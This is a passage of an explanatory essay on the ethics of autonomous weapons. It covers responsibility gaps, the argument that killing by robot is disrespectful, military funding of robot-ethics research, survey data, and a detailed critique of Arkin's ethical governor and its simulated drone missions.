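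Wood (2026) extends this to weapons that nobody can supervise or recall after launch. His example is an office thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels and adjusts the heating. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, which harms a visiting colleague who has a medical condition. Wood says that even if the owner could change the settings only early in the morning, he had control of the thermostat and was at fault for not thinking of the colleague. Soldiers can similarly control a weapon by setting limits in advance on what it may attack and where. Wood calls a system used in this way "will-extending", and contrasts it with a "will-offloading" system, which replaces its user's will.

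A colonel who sent a drone to destroy tanks in empty desert for two hours would be extending her will. The valley drone, which hunted infantry for three weeks while revising what it counted as an attack, looks less like an extension of its user's will. Wood's distinction therefore works better as a test of which weapons leave someone responsible than as proof that they all do. Sparrow could accept much of it, since his argument does not concern weapons that simply carry out their users' intentions. Wood also assumes that armies and states act in good faith, so his argument does not cover an army that leaves the limits vague to avoid blame.

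The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes the opposite approach and argues for blaming the machine itself. It argues that any robot that has to tell friend from foe will sometimes get it wrong, so engineers should want military robots that can understand and respond to human blame. Officers could then blame the valley drone, and it would stop treating dropped objects as a threat, which might save the next group that surrenders. Sparrow would presumably call this repair rather than punishment, because the drone does not suffer.

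### Would a gap matter?

For Simpson and Müller, the main question about killer robots is whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly. They want public authorities to regulate how companies design and make the weapons, but they do not think the case for using them depends on finding someone to blame. People already think this way about engineering. If a town builds a bridge to a reasonable standard and an exceptional flood destroys it, people may die without anyone being at fault.

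If one misread surrender in 200 was an acceptable rate, an occasional death within that rate might likewise be nobody's fault. But the valley drone had changed since the tests, so the rate no longer applied to it. A regulator who followed Simpson and Müller's view would have to forbid learning in the field or require new tests each time the weapon changed. Either rule would have stopped the third week's patrol, and neither assumes a responsibility gap.

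Sparrow would object to the comparison with the bridge, because a town builds a bridge for the people who cross it, while an army sends a drone to kill people who never agreed to the risk. He also rejects the idea that a low error rate settles the matter. He writes that an army that deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by pointing out that others kill three. But an error within a well-chosen tolerance may be neither deliberate nor negligent.

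Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), challenges those who worry about gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they are bad. He is not convinced that either the consequences of gaps or the rules of just war give reason for concern. Himmelreich, who has a similar doubt, points out that his own definition of a gap also covers harm done by animals, which few people consider a moral scandal. John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that gaps can be welcome because a machine could spare people the burden of making a terrible choice. His argument does not apply in the valley, where one choice was obviously right.

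Danaher also gave one of the best reasons to worry about a responsibility gap. In a 2016 paper, he argued that people want to punish somebody when an agent causes harm. If nobody deserves the punishment, there is a "retribution gap" between what people want and what they can justly have. They may then blame the wrong person, companies may encourage them to blame the robot, and over time they may lose trust in the law. His argument doesn't depend on Sparrow's idea of respect for the enemy, so it should also concern people who judge weapons by their consequences.

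Kneer and Christen (2024) tested part of this in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Everyone read a story, based on Sparrow's case, in which a General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory and its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Some read that the pilot was an experienced human, and the others that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

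On average, people rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility above the middle of the scale, though well below the human pilot's. They also held the general more responsible when he had sent an AI than when he had sent a human. If they had shared Sparrow's view, they would have given both the general and the AI pilot low ratings. The average for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions, so people seem to have shifted some of the blame to the general when the pilot was a machine.

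This supports Danaher's claim that people look for someone to blame. It does not show that the general deserves the blame, and those who think commanders are responsible can say the result simply reflects common sense. The blame people placed on the machine is more awkward for everyone, because almost no philosopher thinks a machine of this kind deserves any. If the army told the relatives in the valley that the deaths were within tolerance and nobody was at fault, they would probably not accept it. But the experiment used a single story about a deliberate war crime, and people might be more forgiving of an honest mistake.

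### From responsibility to respect

By the time he wrote "Robots and Respect", Sparrow had come to doubt how far his responsibility argument reached. He grants there that a robot may simply be a tool an officer uses to kill people. The officer does not know exactly whom the robot will kill, but neither does a missile officer who fires at a set of coordinates. If respect for the enemy requires a relationship between killer and victim, the officer who launches a robot can have one with the people it kills.

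Sparrow then argues that this relationship is one of disrespect. What counts as respect depends partly on convention. Soldiers may kill an enemy in horrible ways but may not mutilate his corpse, even though this causes him no further suffering, because people see it as an insult to his humanity. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that are allowed to kill, and infers that most people see sending a robot to kill someone as a similar insult. He concludes that states should ban such weapons as evil in themselves.

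Defenders of robots had argued that a missile does the same damage whether a person or a robot fires it. Sparrow replies that an officer who sends a robot to fire the missile is using the robot to kill, and that this way of killing can be disrespectful even if the missile is an ordinary one.

On this argument, the colonel's mistake was to send the drone at all. Sending it would have wronged the enemy even if it had recognised every surrender and killed only soldiers who were still fighting. The argument does not depend on free will, learning or who is to blame, so it avoids most of the replies to the 2007 paper. It does, however, depend on public opinion. Sparrow admits that this makes the case against robots "much weaker than critics might prefer", and the objection would presumably fade if people got used to the weapons.

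Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, reply that there is no real moral difference between robots and weapons that armies already accept. They add that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, but expected robots to kill fewer civilians, sending the robots would fit an ordinary understanding of respect. This second argument is persuasive about civilians, but Sparrow was mainly concerned with what soldiers owe the enemies they intend to kill.

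In a rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), Sparrow concedes that it is hard to explain why any weapon is evil in itself. An army can put landmines behind a fence, where they will not hurt civilians, and some permitted weapons cause as much suffering as prohibited ones. Existing bans face the same difficulties, so these are not a special problem for the case against robots, but they also do not show that sending a robot is disrespectful.

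Participants in Kneer and Christen's experiment rated the bombing about equally wrong whether an AI or a human carried it out. If people see killing by robot as a special insult, they might be expected to judge the AI version more harshly. The result is only weak evidence against Sparrow, though, because massacring prisoners is so clearly wrong that an extra insult might not have affected the ratings. A better test would compare a robot and a soldier who each lawfully kill an enemy who is still fighting.

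## Why did the US military pay for research on robot ethics?

Sparrow had become interested in killer robots partly because he noticed how much robotics research the military funded. By the time "Killer Robots" appeared in 2007, some of that funding was going to ethics. The US Army was paying Arkin to design software that would keep a robot within the laws of war. The US Navy soon gave grants to Lin, Bekey and Abney at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) to study the risks of armed robots.

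Both services were under pressure to buy more robots. In October 2000, the U.S. Congress set a goal in *Public Law 106–398* for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. It also reserved $100 million for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help demonstrate such machines. The law was milder than the mandates and deadlines Lin and colleagues describe, because it set only a goal, counted remotely controlled machines towards it, and limited the ground target to vehicles from the Future Combat Systems project.

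The pressure for autonomy had more to do with cost. Canning and Dabringer, in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*, count over 7,000 unmanned aircraft in American service in 2010, compared with 167 in 2001. People are usually the largest cost over a weapon's lifetime, and controlling a weapon remotely does not reduce the number of people needed, so the services wanted one operator to run many machines. The Department of Defense, in its *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* (2007), repeated the two targets from Congress and promised to "pursue greater autonomy". The roadmap's six goals deal mostly with compatible equipment, testing and cost. According to Lin and colleagues, it never uses the word "ethics" and acknowledges risk only in a sentence about privacy.

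The armed forces had a legal reason to care about robot ethics. Military lawyers review each new American weapon before full production and ask, among other things, whether it can distinguish lawful targets from protected people. A robot that chose its own targets would have to pass this review, so a service that wanted one needed to know whether software could apply the laws of war. Lin and colleagues add the political reason that abuses by soldiers damage support for a war, and robots that feel no anger or fear might commit fewer of them.

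### Arkin's contract with the Army

The Army Research Office began funding Arkin in July 2006, under contract W911NF-06-1-0252. The final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes a three-year project with two aims. The first was to find out what soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public thought about robots that kill. The second was to build an ethical code into a robot's control software, and this work led to the ethical governor.

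The project was small. Its final report lists three graduate students working half time, one undergraduate, and a tenth of Arkin's time. The project produced a book, five technical reports, seven published papers and much publicity. Arkin gave 26 talks, many of them to military audiences, including a naval weapons laboratory, an Air Force symposium on unmanned aircraft and an Army study group on armed ground robots. He also spoke to bioethicists at Yale and Methodists in Virginia.

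Arkin hoped for robots that might act more humanely than soldiers under stress, for warnings to commanders about the ethical consequences of using such robots, and for accountability built in from the start. The survey was meant to help the military determine the "most effective and appropriate usage" of robotic weapons. The project was therefore largely based on the assumption that the Army would use these weapons, and it focused on how, although survey respondents could say that the Army should not use them.

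### What people told the Army

Moshkina and Arkin recruited respondents mostly online. They advertised in a robotics society's newsletter and magazine, handed out leaflets at robotics events, and posted invitations to newsgroups and discussion groups on sites such as Myspace. Articles in The Economist and Der Spiegel brought in others. Respondents had to request a personal link, which made it harder to answer twice. The researchers also wrote directly to 268 politicians in Georgia and Oregon, and 13 responded. In all, 517 people took part between the spring and October of 2007, and 430 gave answers complete enough to use.

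The volunteers were an unusual group. Of the 430, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking. Some had more than one kind of experience, and only 116 had none. Just 11% were women. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology and robots. Of the 87 people who did not finish, 43% stopped at the questions about when it would be acceptable to use soldiers and robots, and Moshkina and Arkin suspected that the topic made them uncomfortable. They treated most groups' results as a rough description and ran statistical tests only on the roboticists' answers.

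The main questions compared a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot. On average, acceptance fell with each step away from the human, but it varied widely between roles. The table gives the share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed that each use was acceptable.

| Use | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
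| Six roles, average | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |
| Taking human life, average of four situations | 68% | 56% | 33% |
| Taking human life in covert operations at home | 58% | 46% | 22% |

Most respondents accepted using an autonomous robot to scout, but only a third accepted using one when the questions mentioned taking human life. Support for the lethal use was highest among respondents with experience in policymaking (45%) or the military (44%), and lowest among those with no experience in any of the three fields the survey asked about (25%).

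The survey also asked people to assume that the robots would follow the same laws of war as soldiers. So most of this rather robot-friendly group did not want an autonomous machine to kill even if Arkin's software worked. This fits Sparrow's later claim that many people see killing by robot as wrong in itself, but some respondents may not have believed that a robot would follow the laws.

Sixty-six percent of respondents wanted to hold robots to higher ethical standards than soldiers, 32% to the same standards and 2% to lower ones. This result suggests that the public might expect much more of robots than Arkin did, since he often argued that a robot only had to behave better than human soldiers. Fifty-nine percent also thought a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order, although 16% strongly disagreed.

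When asked who would be responsible if an autonomous robot killed someone by mistake, 77% of respondents put significant blame on senior military authorities, 71% on the robot's designer, 58% on politicians and 41% on the robot itself. Like the participants in Kneer and Christen's later experiment, they readily assigned blame. Only about 40% blamed the designer when a soldier controlled the robot.

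The survey result least welcome to an army was probably that 69% thought robots would make wars easier to start, while only 5% thought they would make them harder to start. Of the respondents, 79% also saw saving soldiers' lives as a significant benefit of robots. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that the two answers are connected, since a government that expects fewer losses may be readier to fight. The survey measured opinion, so it can't show whether robots would cause more wars. But it does point to a risk that better software in the robot would not remove, and might increase if it made the weapons more respectable.

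### The Navy's report

The Office of Naval Research funded a broader study, "Autonomous Military Robotics: Risk, Ethics, and Design", which Lin and colleagues finished in December 2008 and Cal Poly released in February 2009. It covers robot programming, the laws of war, legal liability, public attitudes and the possibility of robot rights. Lin and colleagues wrote that they wanted to guide research on military robots responsibly without encumbering it, and to "head off a potential backlash that serves no one's interests". As a warning, they cited genetically modified food, where they thought companies and regulators had waited too long to address public worries and a backlash had held up progress.

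Accidents could also cause a backlash. In October 2007 a semi-autonomous South African army cannon malfunctioned, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. Lin and colleagues expected more accidents, and described a "first-generation problem" in which nobody would know exactly which mistakes autonomous robots make until the robots had made them.

Their main recommendations were about how to introduce the machines:

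- Engineers should aim for robots that behave at least as ethically as human soldiers, since a perfectly ethical robot is too much to ask.
- Until someone can program morality more fully, the laws of war and rules of engagement may serve as a substitute. In the longer term, engineers should combine fixed rules with learning, perhaps to give the robot something like a warrior's code of honour.
- The military should test robots rigorously, introduce them gradually, and tell the public more about its plans.
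- Lawyers and officers need to clarify who is responsible when a robot causes an accident.

They thought the most urgent problem was telling combatants from civilians, which they called a "daunting" challenge. In the meantime, they suggested, the military could confine lethal robots to a designated "kill box", allow them to attack only machines or weapons, arm them with less lethal weapons, or leave out any programming for self-defence so that they would not shoot first in uncertain situations.

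Lin and colleagues considered a pause in research but rejected it because they thought most of the dangers were not imminent and ethicists could study them while engineers carried on. Yet they also said more work was needed on whether armies could legally and morally use autonomous robots at all. Leaving that question open while recommending how to introduce the robots is a little odd, but it makes more sense if they assumed, as they seem to have, that someone would build the machines anyway.

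### Canning's bow and archer

John Canning, of the Naval Surface Warfare Center, had worked out in more detail the idea of attacking only weapons. He thought a robot might attack the enemy's "bow" or "arrow" by itself, but that a human should decide whether to attack the "archer". An autonomous robot could shoot at a missile launcher or an incoming missile, but would need an operator's approval to shoot at a soldier.

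Canning objected to Arkin's governor because complex software almost always has bugs when it first goes into use, even after extensive testing, and nobody could be sure of having found the last one. He also objected that the governor would let a machine choose people to kill. Pentagon lawyers had told him that such a weapon was unlikely to pass a legal review, because insurgents and civilians look alike and even soldiers struggle to tell them apart. But the Navy's lawyers thought a robot that targeted only objects might be allowed to fire without a human's approval.

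This had precedents. The Navy's Aegis air-defence system and the Army's Patriot missiles both had automatic modes, and the CAPTOR sea mine attacked submarines but not surface ships. Many states have banned mines that target people, while anti-tank mines remain legal. Canning's "dream machine" would go further. It would walk up to an enemy soldier, take his rifle, saw it in half and hand back the pieces. More realistically, a robot might drive a soldier away from his weapon with a non-lethal device, or disable a tank by piercing its gun barrel.

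Recognising a tank is much easier than recognising a combatant, so the proposal avoids part of the hardest technical problem. But tanks and ships have crews. Canning and Dabringer answer that the crews are lawful targets anyway, so some deaths among them may be acceptable. This is legally correct, but it means a robot that officially targets only weapons could kill many people without anyone approving the attack, and Sparrow would still ask who was responsible for those deaths.

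Rifles are an even harder problem, because civilians in many war zones also carry them and a bullet aimed at a rifle is likely to hit its owner. Against infantry, the proposal therefore depends almost entirely on effective non-lethal weapons. It is most clearly useful against missiles, empty vehicles and other robots, but few people had objected to autonomous attacks on those targets.

### Did the money buy legitimacy?

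Sharkey warned in 2007 that the military might use ethics research as cover. In Lin and colleagues' account of this worry, defence organisations could point to the ethicists and roboticists they were paying, then go ahead without any real plan to reduce the risks. This could happen even if the researchers were sincere.

Lin and colleagues reply that the military would benefit from taking the problems seriously, and that anyone could check whether it did by looking, for example, at how much it spent on ethics and whether it ignored the experts' advice. They concede that by the time outsiders noticed that it hadn't, it might be too late for the people harmed.

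The military does poorly on the first test. A few graduate students and a preliminary report from Cal Poly were a very small effort beside the $100 million that Congress had set aside in a single year for demonstrating unmanned combat vehicles. The result of the second test is more ambiguous. In *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a set of slides for a defence industry audience, Arkin (2014) lists the military's reasons for wanting robots: needing fewer soldiers, fighting over larger areas, striking further away and losing fewer of its own people. Arkin notes that reducing ethical violations "does not yet appear anywhere". So five years after the Army's project ended, its main idea had apparently not become an official aim. But this also counts against the theory that the research was a cover story, since a military using it as cover would presumably have advertised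 it.

Arkin's slides list three decades of defence funding and private consulting for DARPA, Lockheed Martin and Foster-Miller, which made the SWORDS robot. They also list the military's co-opting of ethics research among reasons against autonomous weapons. Arkin answered that scientists should not run away from the ethical problems their inventions create, whether or not they work on weapons. Despite his defence funding, Arkin favoured a moratorium on autonomous weapons in the same slides, though not a ban.

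The funded researchers also published things their sponsors might not have wanted to read, including the survey's finding about easier wars and Cal Poly's doubts about distinguishing civilians. They talked to critics too. Lin and colleagues thank Sharkey and Sparrow for helpful discussions and Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, for advice and contributions. A press release from Cal Poly's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), lists Asaro as one of three consultants the project retained. Within a year all three critics had helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, so talking to the Navy's researchers had evidently not changed their minds.

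There is thus little evidence that the money bought particular conclusions, but it probably influenced which questions got studied. Both projects studied how to make armed robots acceptable, and neither the Army nor the Navy seems to have paid for a comparable study of how to do without them. A reader who saw only the funded work could easily conclude that the remaining problems were technical. The press release also praised the Navy for its foresight in supporting the study, which gave the service some of the credit that Sharkey was worried about.

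The US military has continued to fund this kind of research. In 2014 the Office of Naval Research funded a project led by Tufts University on moral reasoning in robots, and Arkin's slides from that year mention related work at the Naval Postgraduate School and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The most recent large effort is DARPA's ASIMOV programme, named after the science fiction writer who invented the Three Laws of Robotics. DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts for it, including one to the University of New South Wales, whose academics work on it with colleagues from Arizona State University, according to the latter's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). The contractors do not build weapons for the programme. They simulate military scenarios of increasing ethical difficulty to develop numerical benchmarks for how well an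 autonomous weapon would handle them. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, admitted that nobody knew whether this was possible. Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab also hold contracts, so weapons makers are helping to design a test that their own products may one day have to pass. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* gives the programme's length as 24 months, so contracts announced in December 2024 would run until about the end of 2026. DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the programme's official page, listed no results as of January 2026.

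## How was the ethical governor meant to work?

The ethical governor was the main piece of software Arkin built with the Army's money. Its job was to keep a robot's use of force within the laws of war. Arkin borrowed the name from the governor on James Watt's steam engines, which kept an engine's speed within safe limits. Watt's governor was a pair of heavy balls on a spinning shaft. When the engine ran too fast, the balls swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve, which slowed the engine.

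*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the governor as an add-on component between a robot's controller, which decides what to do, and the motors and weapons that do it. The controller could propose any attack, but no weapon would fire until the governor had checked and approved it. The check applied only to lethal actions, so the robot could move and observe without it.

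Arkin also considered building the rules into every part of the controller, so that it would never propose an unlawful attack. Arkin and Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, compare this to shovelling less coal into the engine. But Arkin had only initial ideas about how to do this, and a separate component was easier to add to an existing robot. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally credit Arkin's team with the first software that reasoned explicitly about ethics.

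### What counts as an ethical response

Arkin set out the theory in a 2007 technical report. He represented each stimulus the robot perceives as a pair of values, (*p*, λ), where *p* is a category, such as "combatant", and λ (lambda) measures how certain that classification is. A behaviour is a function that turns a stimulus into a response, as when a robot detects an obstacle and stops. A robot runs many behaviours at once, so another function weighs and combines their outputs into one overall response, ρ (rho).

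Let *P* be the set of all responses the robot could make and *L* the lethal ones among them. Let *E* be the lethal responses that satisfy every constraint drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. (Arkin uses longer symbols for the same sets.) The aim is that the robot never makes a response that is in *L* but not in *E*. In its simplest form, the governor is a function *G* that does the following:

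- *G*(ρ) = ρ, if ρ is not lethal or is in *E*
- *G*(ρ) = ø, if ρ is in *L* but not in *E*

The symbol ø stands for the "null response", or doing nothing. In the 2012 account, the governor can also replace a forbidden attack with an acceptable alternative.

"Ethical" here means only that a response satisfies the rules somebody has encoded. The definition is also limited to situations the robot can tell apart. If its sensors cannot distinguish a man raising a rifle from a man raising a walking stick, the two count as one situation in the mathematics, and the robot will treat them alike.

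The certainty measure λ is meant for doubtful cases. Before each mission, someone sets a threshold τ (tau) for each category, and whenever λ is below τ, the response is ø. If the threshold for "combatant" is 0.95 and λ is only 0.90 for a particular man, the robot may not shoot him, but it can move closer for a better look. Arkin and colleagues contrast this with "shooting first and asking questions later".

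Even if the robot's estimates are accurate, a threshold of 0.95 allows up to one wrong identification in 20. If the robot is overconfident, the true error rate could be much higher, and the governor would not detect this because it gets λ from the same perception system that made the mistake. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the governor to illustrate the general problem that a robot has to classify a situation correctly before any encoded rule can help. For example, an unarmed soldier may be entitled to protection, while a civilian who joins the fighting loses it.

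### One decision, step by step

The first half of the governor turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into short statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It posts them on a shared list, which Arkin calls a blackboard. The second half fetches the rules from memory and compares them with the statements.

Each rule is a record containing its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, a description in English for the human operator, a switch that shows whether it is active, and a logical formula. The formula for the rule on cultural property is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". If the robot has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark, the formula is true and the robot may not fire.

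The laws of war are in long-term memory. They apply to every mission, and changing them requires "two-key" permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission are in short-term memory. Prohibitions can come from either source, but obligations to attack come only from the rules of engagement.

The governor then works through these steps:

1. It checks that someone has authorised lethal force, that there is a military necessity, and that a person has accepted responsibility.
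2. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. It evaluates every active prohibition. If even one is true, the robot may not fire. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot asks friendly forces to take him prisoner. Otherwise it reports the problem and makes a new plan.
4. It looks for an obligation to attack. If no obligation is true, the robot continues its mission without firing.
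5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that would cause an acceptable amount of harm. If it finds them, the robot fires.

The governor repeats the process with fresh evidence each time the controller proposes a response.

The fourth step makes the governor stricter than the law, since the robot does not carry out an attack that the rules permit but do not require. Arkin made inaction the default because he treated doing nothing as always ethically permissible. That is not obviously true, since people may die if a robot guarding a village under attack holds its fire.

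The default also protects against some mistakes much better than others. The robot fails to fire if a programmer forgets an obligation, but it may fire when it should not if the programmer forgets a prohibition. Missing evidence has similarly uneven effects. Doubt about whether a man is a soldier stops the attack, but if a hospital is missing from the map, the statement that would trigger the prohibition presumably never reaches the blackboard.

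Arkin and colleagues thought fairly simple logic would be enough, because the laws of war and rules of engagement state relatively clearly what they require and forbid. But their example shows that encoding a rule can change it. Their English description forbids attacks on cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science, while the formula forbids attacks on a target *near* such property. The encoded rule is in some ways stricter, and somebody had to decide what counted as near.

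### Choosing a weapon

The first four steps determine whether the robot may attack a target. The fifth applies proportionality to determine how it attacks. Arkin's team gave their simulated drone a choice of weapons and invented figures for how each would perform. The table shows some of these figures for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles.

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the target | Danger radius for soldiers | Danger radius for civilians | Danger radius for buildings |
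|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 feet | 1 foot | 0.5 feet |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 feet | 20 feet | 10 feet |
| GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb | 90% | 1,000 feet | 2,000 feet | 500 feet |

The radius for civilians is always twice the radius for soldiers, presumably as a safety margin, since an explosion affects both groups in the same way.

The program starts with the most effective weapon. It goes through the release points from which that weapon would destroy the target and discards any that would break a prohibition. It then estimates the "carnage" for each remaining point, which includes damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and friendly forces, and keeps the point with the least. If that amount is acceptable for a target of this importance, the robot fires. If it is too high, or if every point breaks a prohibition, the program moves on to a less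 effective weapon. If no weapon passes these tests, the governor blocks the attack.

Arkin and colleagues present the search as applying Walzer's requirement that soldiers try to reduce the danger to civilians, which Arkin calls the principle of double intention. But the published procedure finds the least harmful way to use the most effective weapon, not the least harmful attack overall. It considers another weapon only if the result is unacceptable. In the table above, the most effective weapon is also by far the most destructive.

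### A funeral and a convoy

In 2009, Arkin's team described two simulated missions. In both, an unmanned aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flies along a fixed route, looking for enemies to attack. It is allowed to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two designated kill zones. The team set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to evaluate.

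In the first mission, the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone, and the controller proposes an attack. The governor's first half records four relevant statements: the robot has identified the target, the target is in a kill zone, it is a group of soldiers, and it is near a cultural landmark, which is how the team classified the cemetery. The last statement triggers the prohibition, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the rule responsible to the planning system.

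Most people would want this result, but the governor reaches it because of the soldiers' location, not because they are burying someone. The rule about landmarks would not have protected them if they had held the funeral in an open field in the same kill zone.

In the second mission, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition blocks the attack outright. This is a little strange, because the convoy is close to the hospital, and being close to some graves was enough to protect the soldiers in the first mission. The team seems to have encoded the two protections differently, so that the landmark rule protects nearby targets while the hospital rule only prohibits attacks that would damage the hospital.

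An obligation also applies, since the rules of engagement for the mission include "Enemy convoys must be engaged". The governor therefore searches for a release point for the GBU-12. It rejects points that would damage the hospital, because of the prohibition, and points that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for this target. It finds a point that spares both buildings and permits the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

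By the team's own figures, Hellfire missiles would probably have been less deadly than the bomb. A Hellfire endangers civilians only within 20 feet, so it would probably have spared the taxi unless the taxi was almost touching the convoy. Each missile has only a 20% chance of destroying the target, but firing all four gives about a 59% chance if those chances are independent. The bomb has a 90% chance but may kill the people in the taxi. Reasonable commanders could disagree about which to use, but the program never compares them, because it stops searching once the bomb passes.

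### The score from 1 to 5

Whether the governor permits the bomb depends on the target's military necessity, scored from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A table sets the maximum collateral damage allowed at each score. The first two columns below come from the prototype. The other two apply its limits to the convoy, assuming that deaths in the taxi count as "low" damage and the destruction of the apartment building as "high".

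| Necessity score | Most collateral damage allowed | Bomb that kills the people in the taxi | Bomb that destroys the apartment building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Low | Permitted | Blocked |
| 3 | Medium | Permitted | Blocked |
| 4 | Medium | Permitted | Blocked |
| 5 | High | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin's team gave small enemy units in the area a score of 2 because the mission involved no known high-priority targets, although they also described the necessity in the convoy case as moderate. At either level, the governor permits the bomb. If someone lowers the score to 1, the bomb becomes impermissible and the program has to try the Hellfire (assuming the obligation to attack convoys still applies), even though nothing has changed on the ground and the bomb is no less dangerous to the people in the taxi.

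Suppose instead that intelligence officers come to believe a senior enemy commander is in the convoy and raise the score to 5. The governor still looks for the release point with the least carnage, so it will avoid the apartment building if it can. But if every point that spares the hospital would destroy the apartment building, it will permit the attack. "High" is the top category and has no upper limit, so the table cannot block anything at a score of 5. The residents of the apartment building have no other protection, because the prohibition that protects the hospital's patients at every score does not cover them.

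People, not the program, therefore make the moral judgment about whether the deaths in the taxi would be excessive. They make it before the aircraft takes off, when they fill in the table, score the target and decide how many deaths count as "low". Arkin's team said that the values in the table were hypothetical, so a real army would have to choose its own. This has some merit, because officers, lawyers and outside critics can argue about a written table, while it is much harder to inspect a pilot's intuition about how many civilian deaths an attack on a convoy would justify.

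A table for single attacks also doesn't account for what has already happened. If ten convoys pass ten taxis, the governor can permit ten attacks, each with "low" collateral damage, without comparing the total with the campaign's aims. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) makes a similar criticism of ethical governors in general, which it describes as judging individual actions or short plans. It proposes keeping a running measure of how far a machine's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable. In Arkin's design, a separate component, the ethical adaptor, handled the robot's reaction to past harm.

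### What the prototype showed

The missions took place in MissionLab, a simulator that Arkin's laboratory developed for autonomous robots. They showed that the governor could apply its rules when it had correct information about what was on the ground. The team did not report how often the governor made mistakes or how it compared with human pilots given the same missions, and two worked examples could not have shown either. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) also complains that no experiments evaluated how well such robots chose between actions in difficult situations. *Machine Ethics*, an overview of the field, calls Arkin's design the earliest proposal for a practical ethical governor but notes that he had not tested it on real robots.

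The most important assumption, which Arkin's team described in 2009 as a major assumption of the research, was that a robot could recognise its targets accurately in the confusion of battle and estimate how certain it was. Arkin and colleagues later admitted that such recognition was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", though they expected machines to surpass humans at it eventually. The simulations of the governor in effect treated this problem as already solved.

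Arkin's final report told the Army that the project had achieved all its goals. This was fair if the goal was to build and demonstrate prototypes, but Arkin was more cautious about whether the approach would work. Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, a blog post from January 2008, reprints the conclusion of the 2007 report, in which Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" and said it was too early to tell whether the venture would succeed. He listed four "daunting problems":

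- translating treaties and battlefield ethics into a form that machines can use in real time
- making sure that the robot's behaviours stay within strict ethical limits
- letting the robot adapt its rules and behaviour after a violation
- making clear who is responsible when a lethal robot goes on a mission

In 2010, after the Army's project had ended, Arkin repeated both warnings and all four problems in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He added a fifth problem, which was developing perception good enough to tell combatants from noncombatants. By then the team had built prototypes that addressed several of these problems, but Arkin evidently did not think they had solved any of them.

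### Does the comparison with Watt hold?

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), Matthias, who named the responsibility gap, argues that the comparison with Watt's steam-engine governor is dangerously misleading because it hides a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself. An army wants to win, and an ethical governor will sometimes stop it from doing something that would help it win. Matthias concludes that the design cannot control robots effectively as long as the people it restrains also build and operate it.

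Matthias put the point more concretely in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. Impartial moral rules would occasionally favour the enemy, and no army wants weapons that do that. Military officials write the rules of engagement in secret, and the public cannot vote on them. Nobody outside a small group of developers can read the program, including the enemy, who has an obvious interest in whether it works. Matthias thought anyone serious about moral robots would have independent outsiders design these components and let the public inspect them.

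Arkin's safeguards do not fully address this. The two-key permission makes it harder for one officer to alter the laws of war stored in the robot's memory, but both keys would presumably belong to the same army. Each rule also has a switch, and someone in that army sets the necessity scores.

A better reply is that the army's interests and the governor's rules overlap more than Matthias allows. An army loses public support when it attacks unlawfully, and the robot would have to pass a legal review. Nicholas Weaver, commenting on the Schneier post, pointed out that anyone who builds an armed robot wants it to identify targets well and limit unintended damage, if only to avoid wasting ammunition. He suggested that "rules of engagement" could replace "ethics" throughout. But the overlap is smallest in the cases where the governor matters most, such as when a valuable target is hiding in an apartment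 building. Wanting to aim well and save ammunition doesn't give the army a reason to spare the residents, and the army can raise the score to 5.

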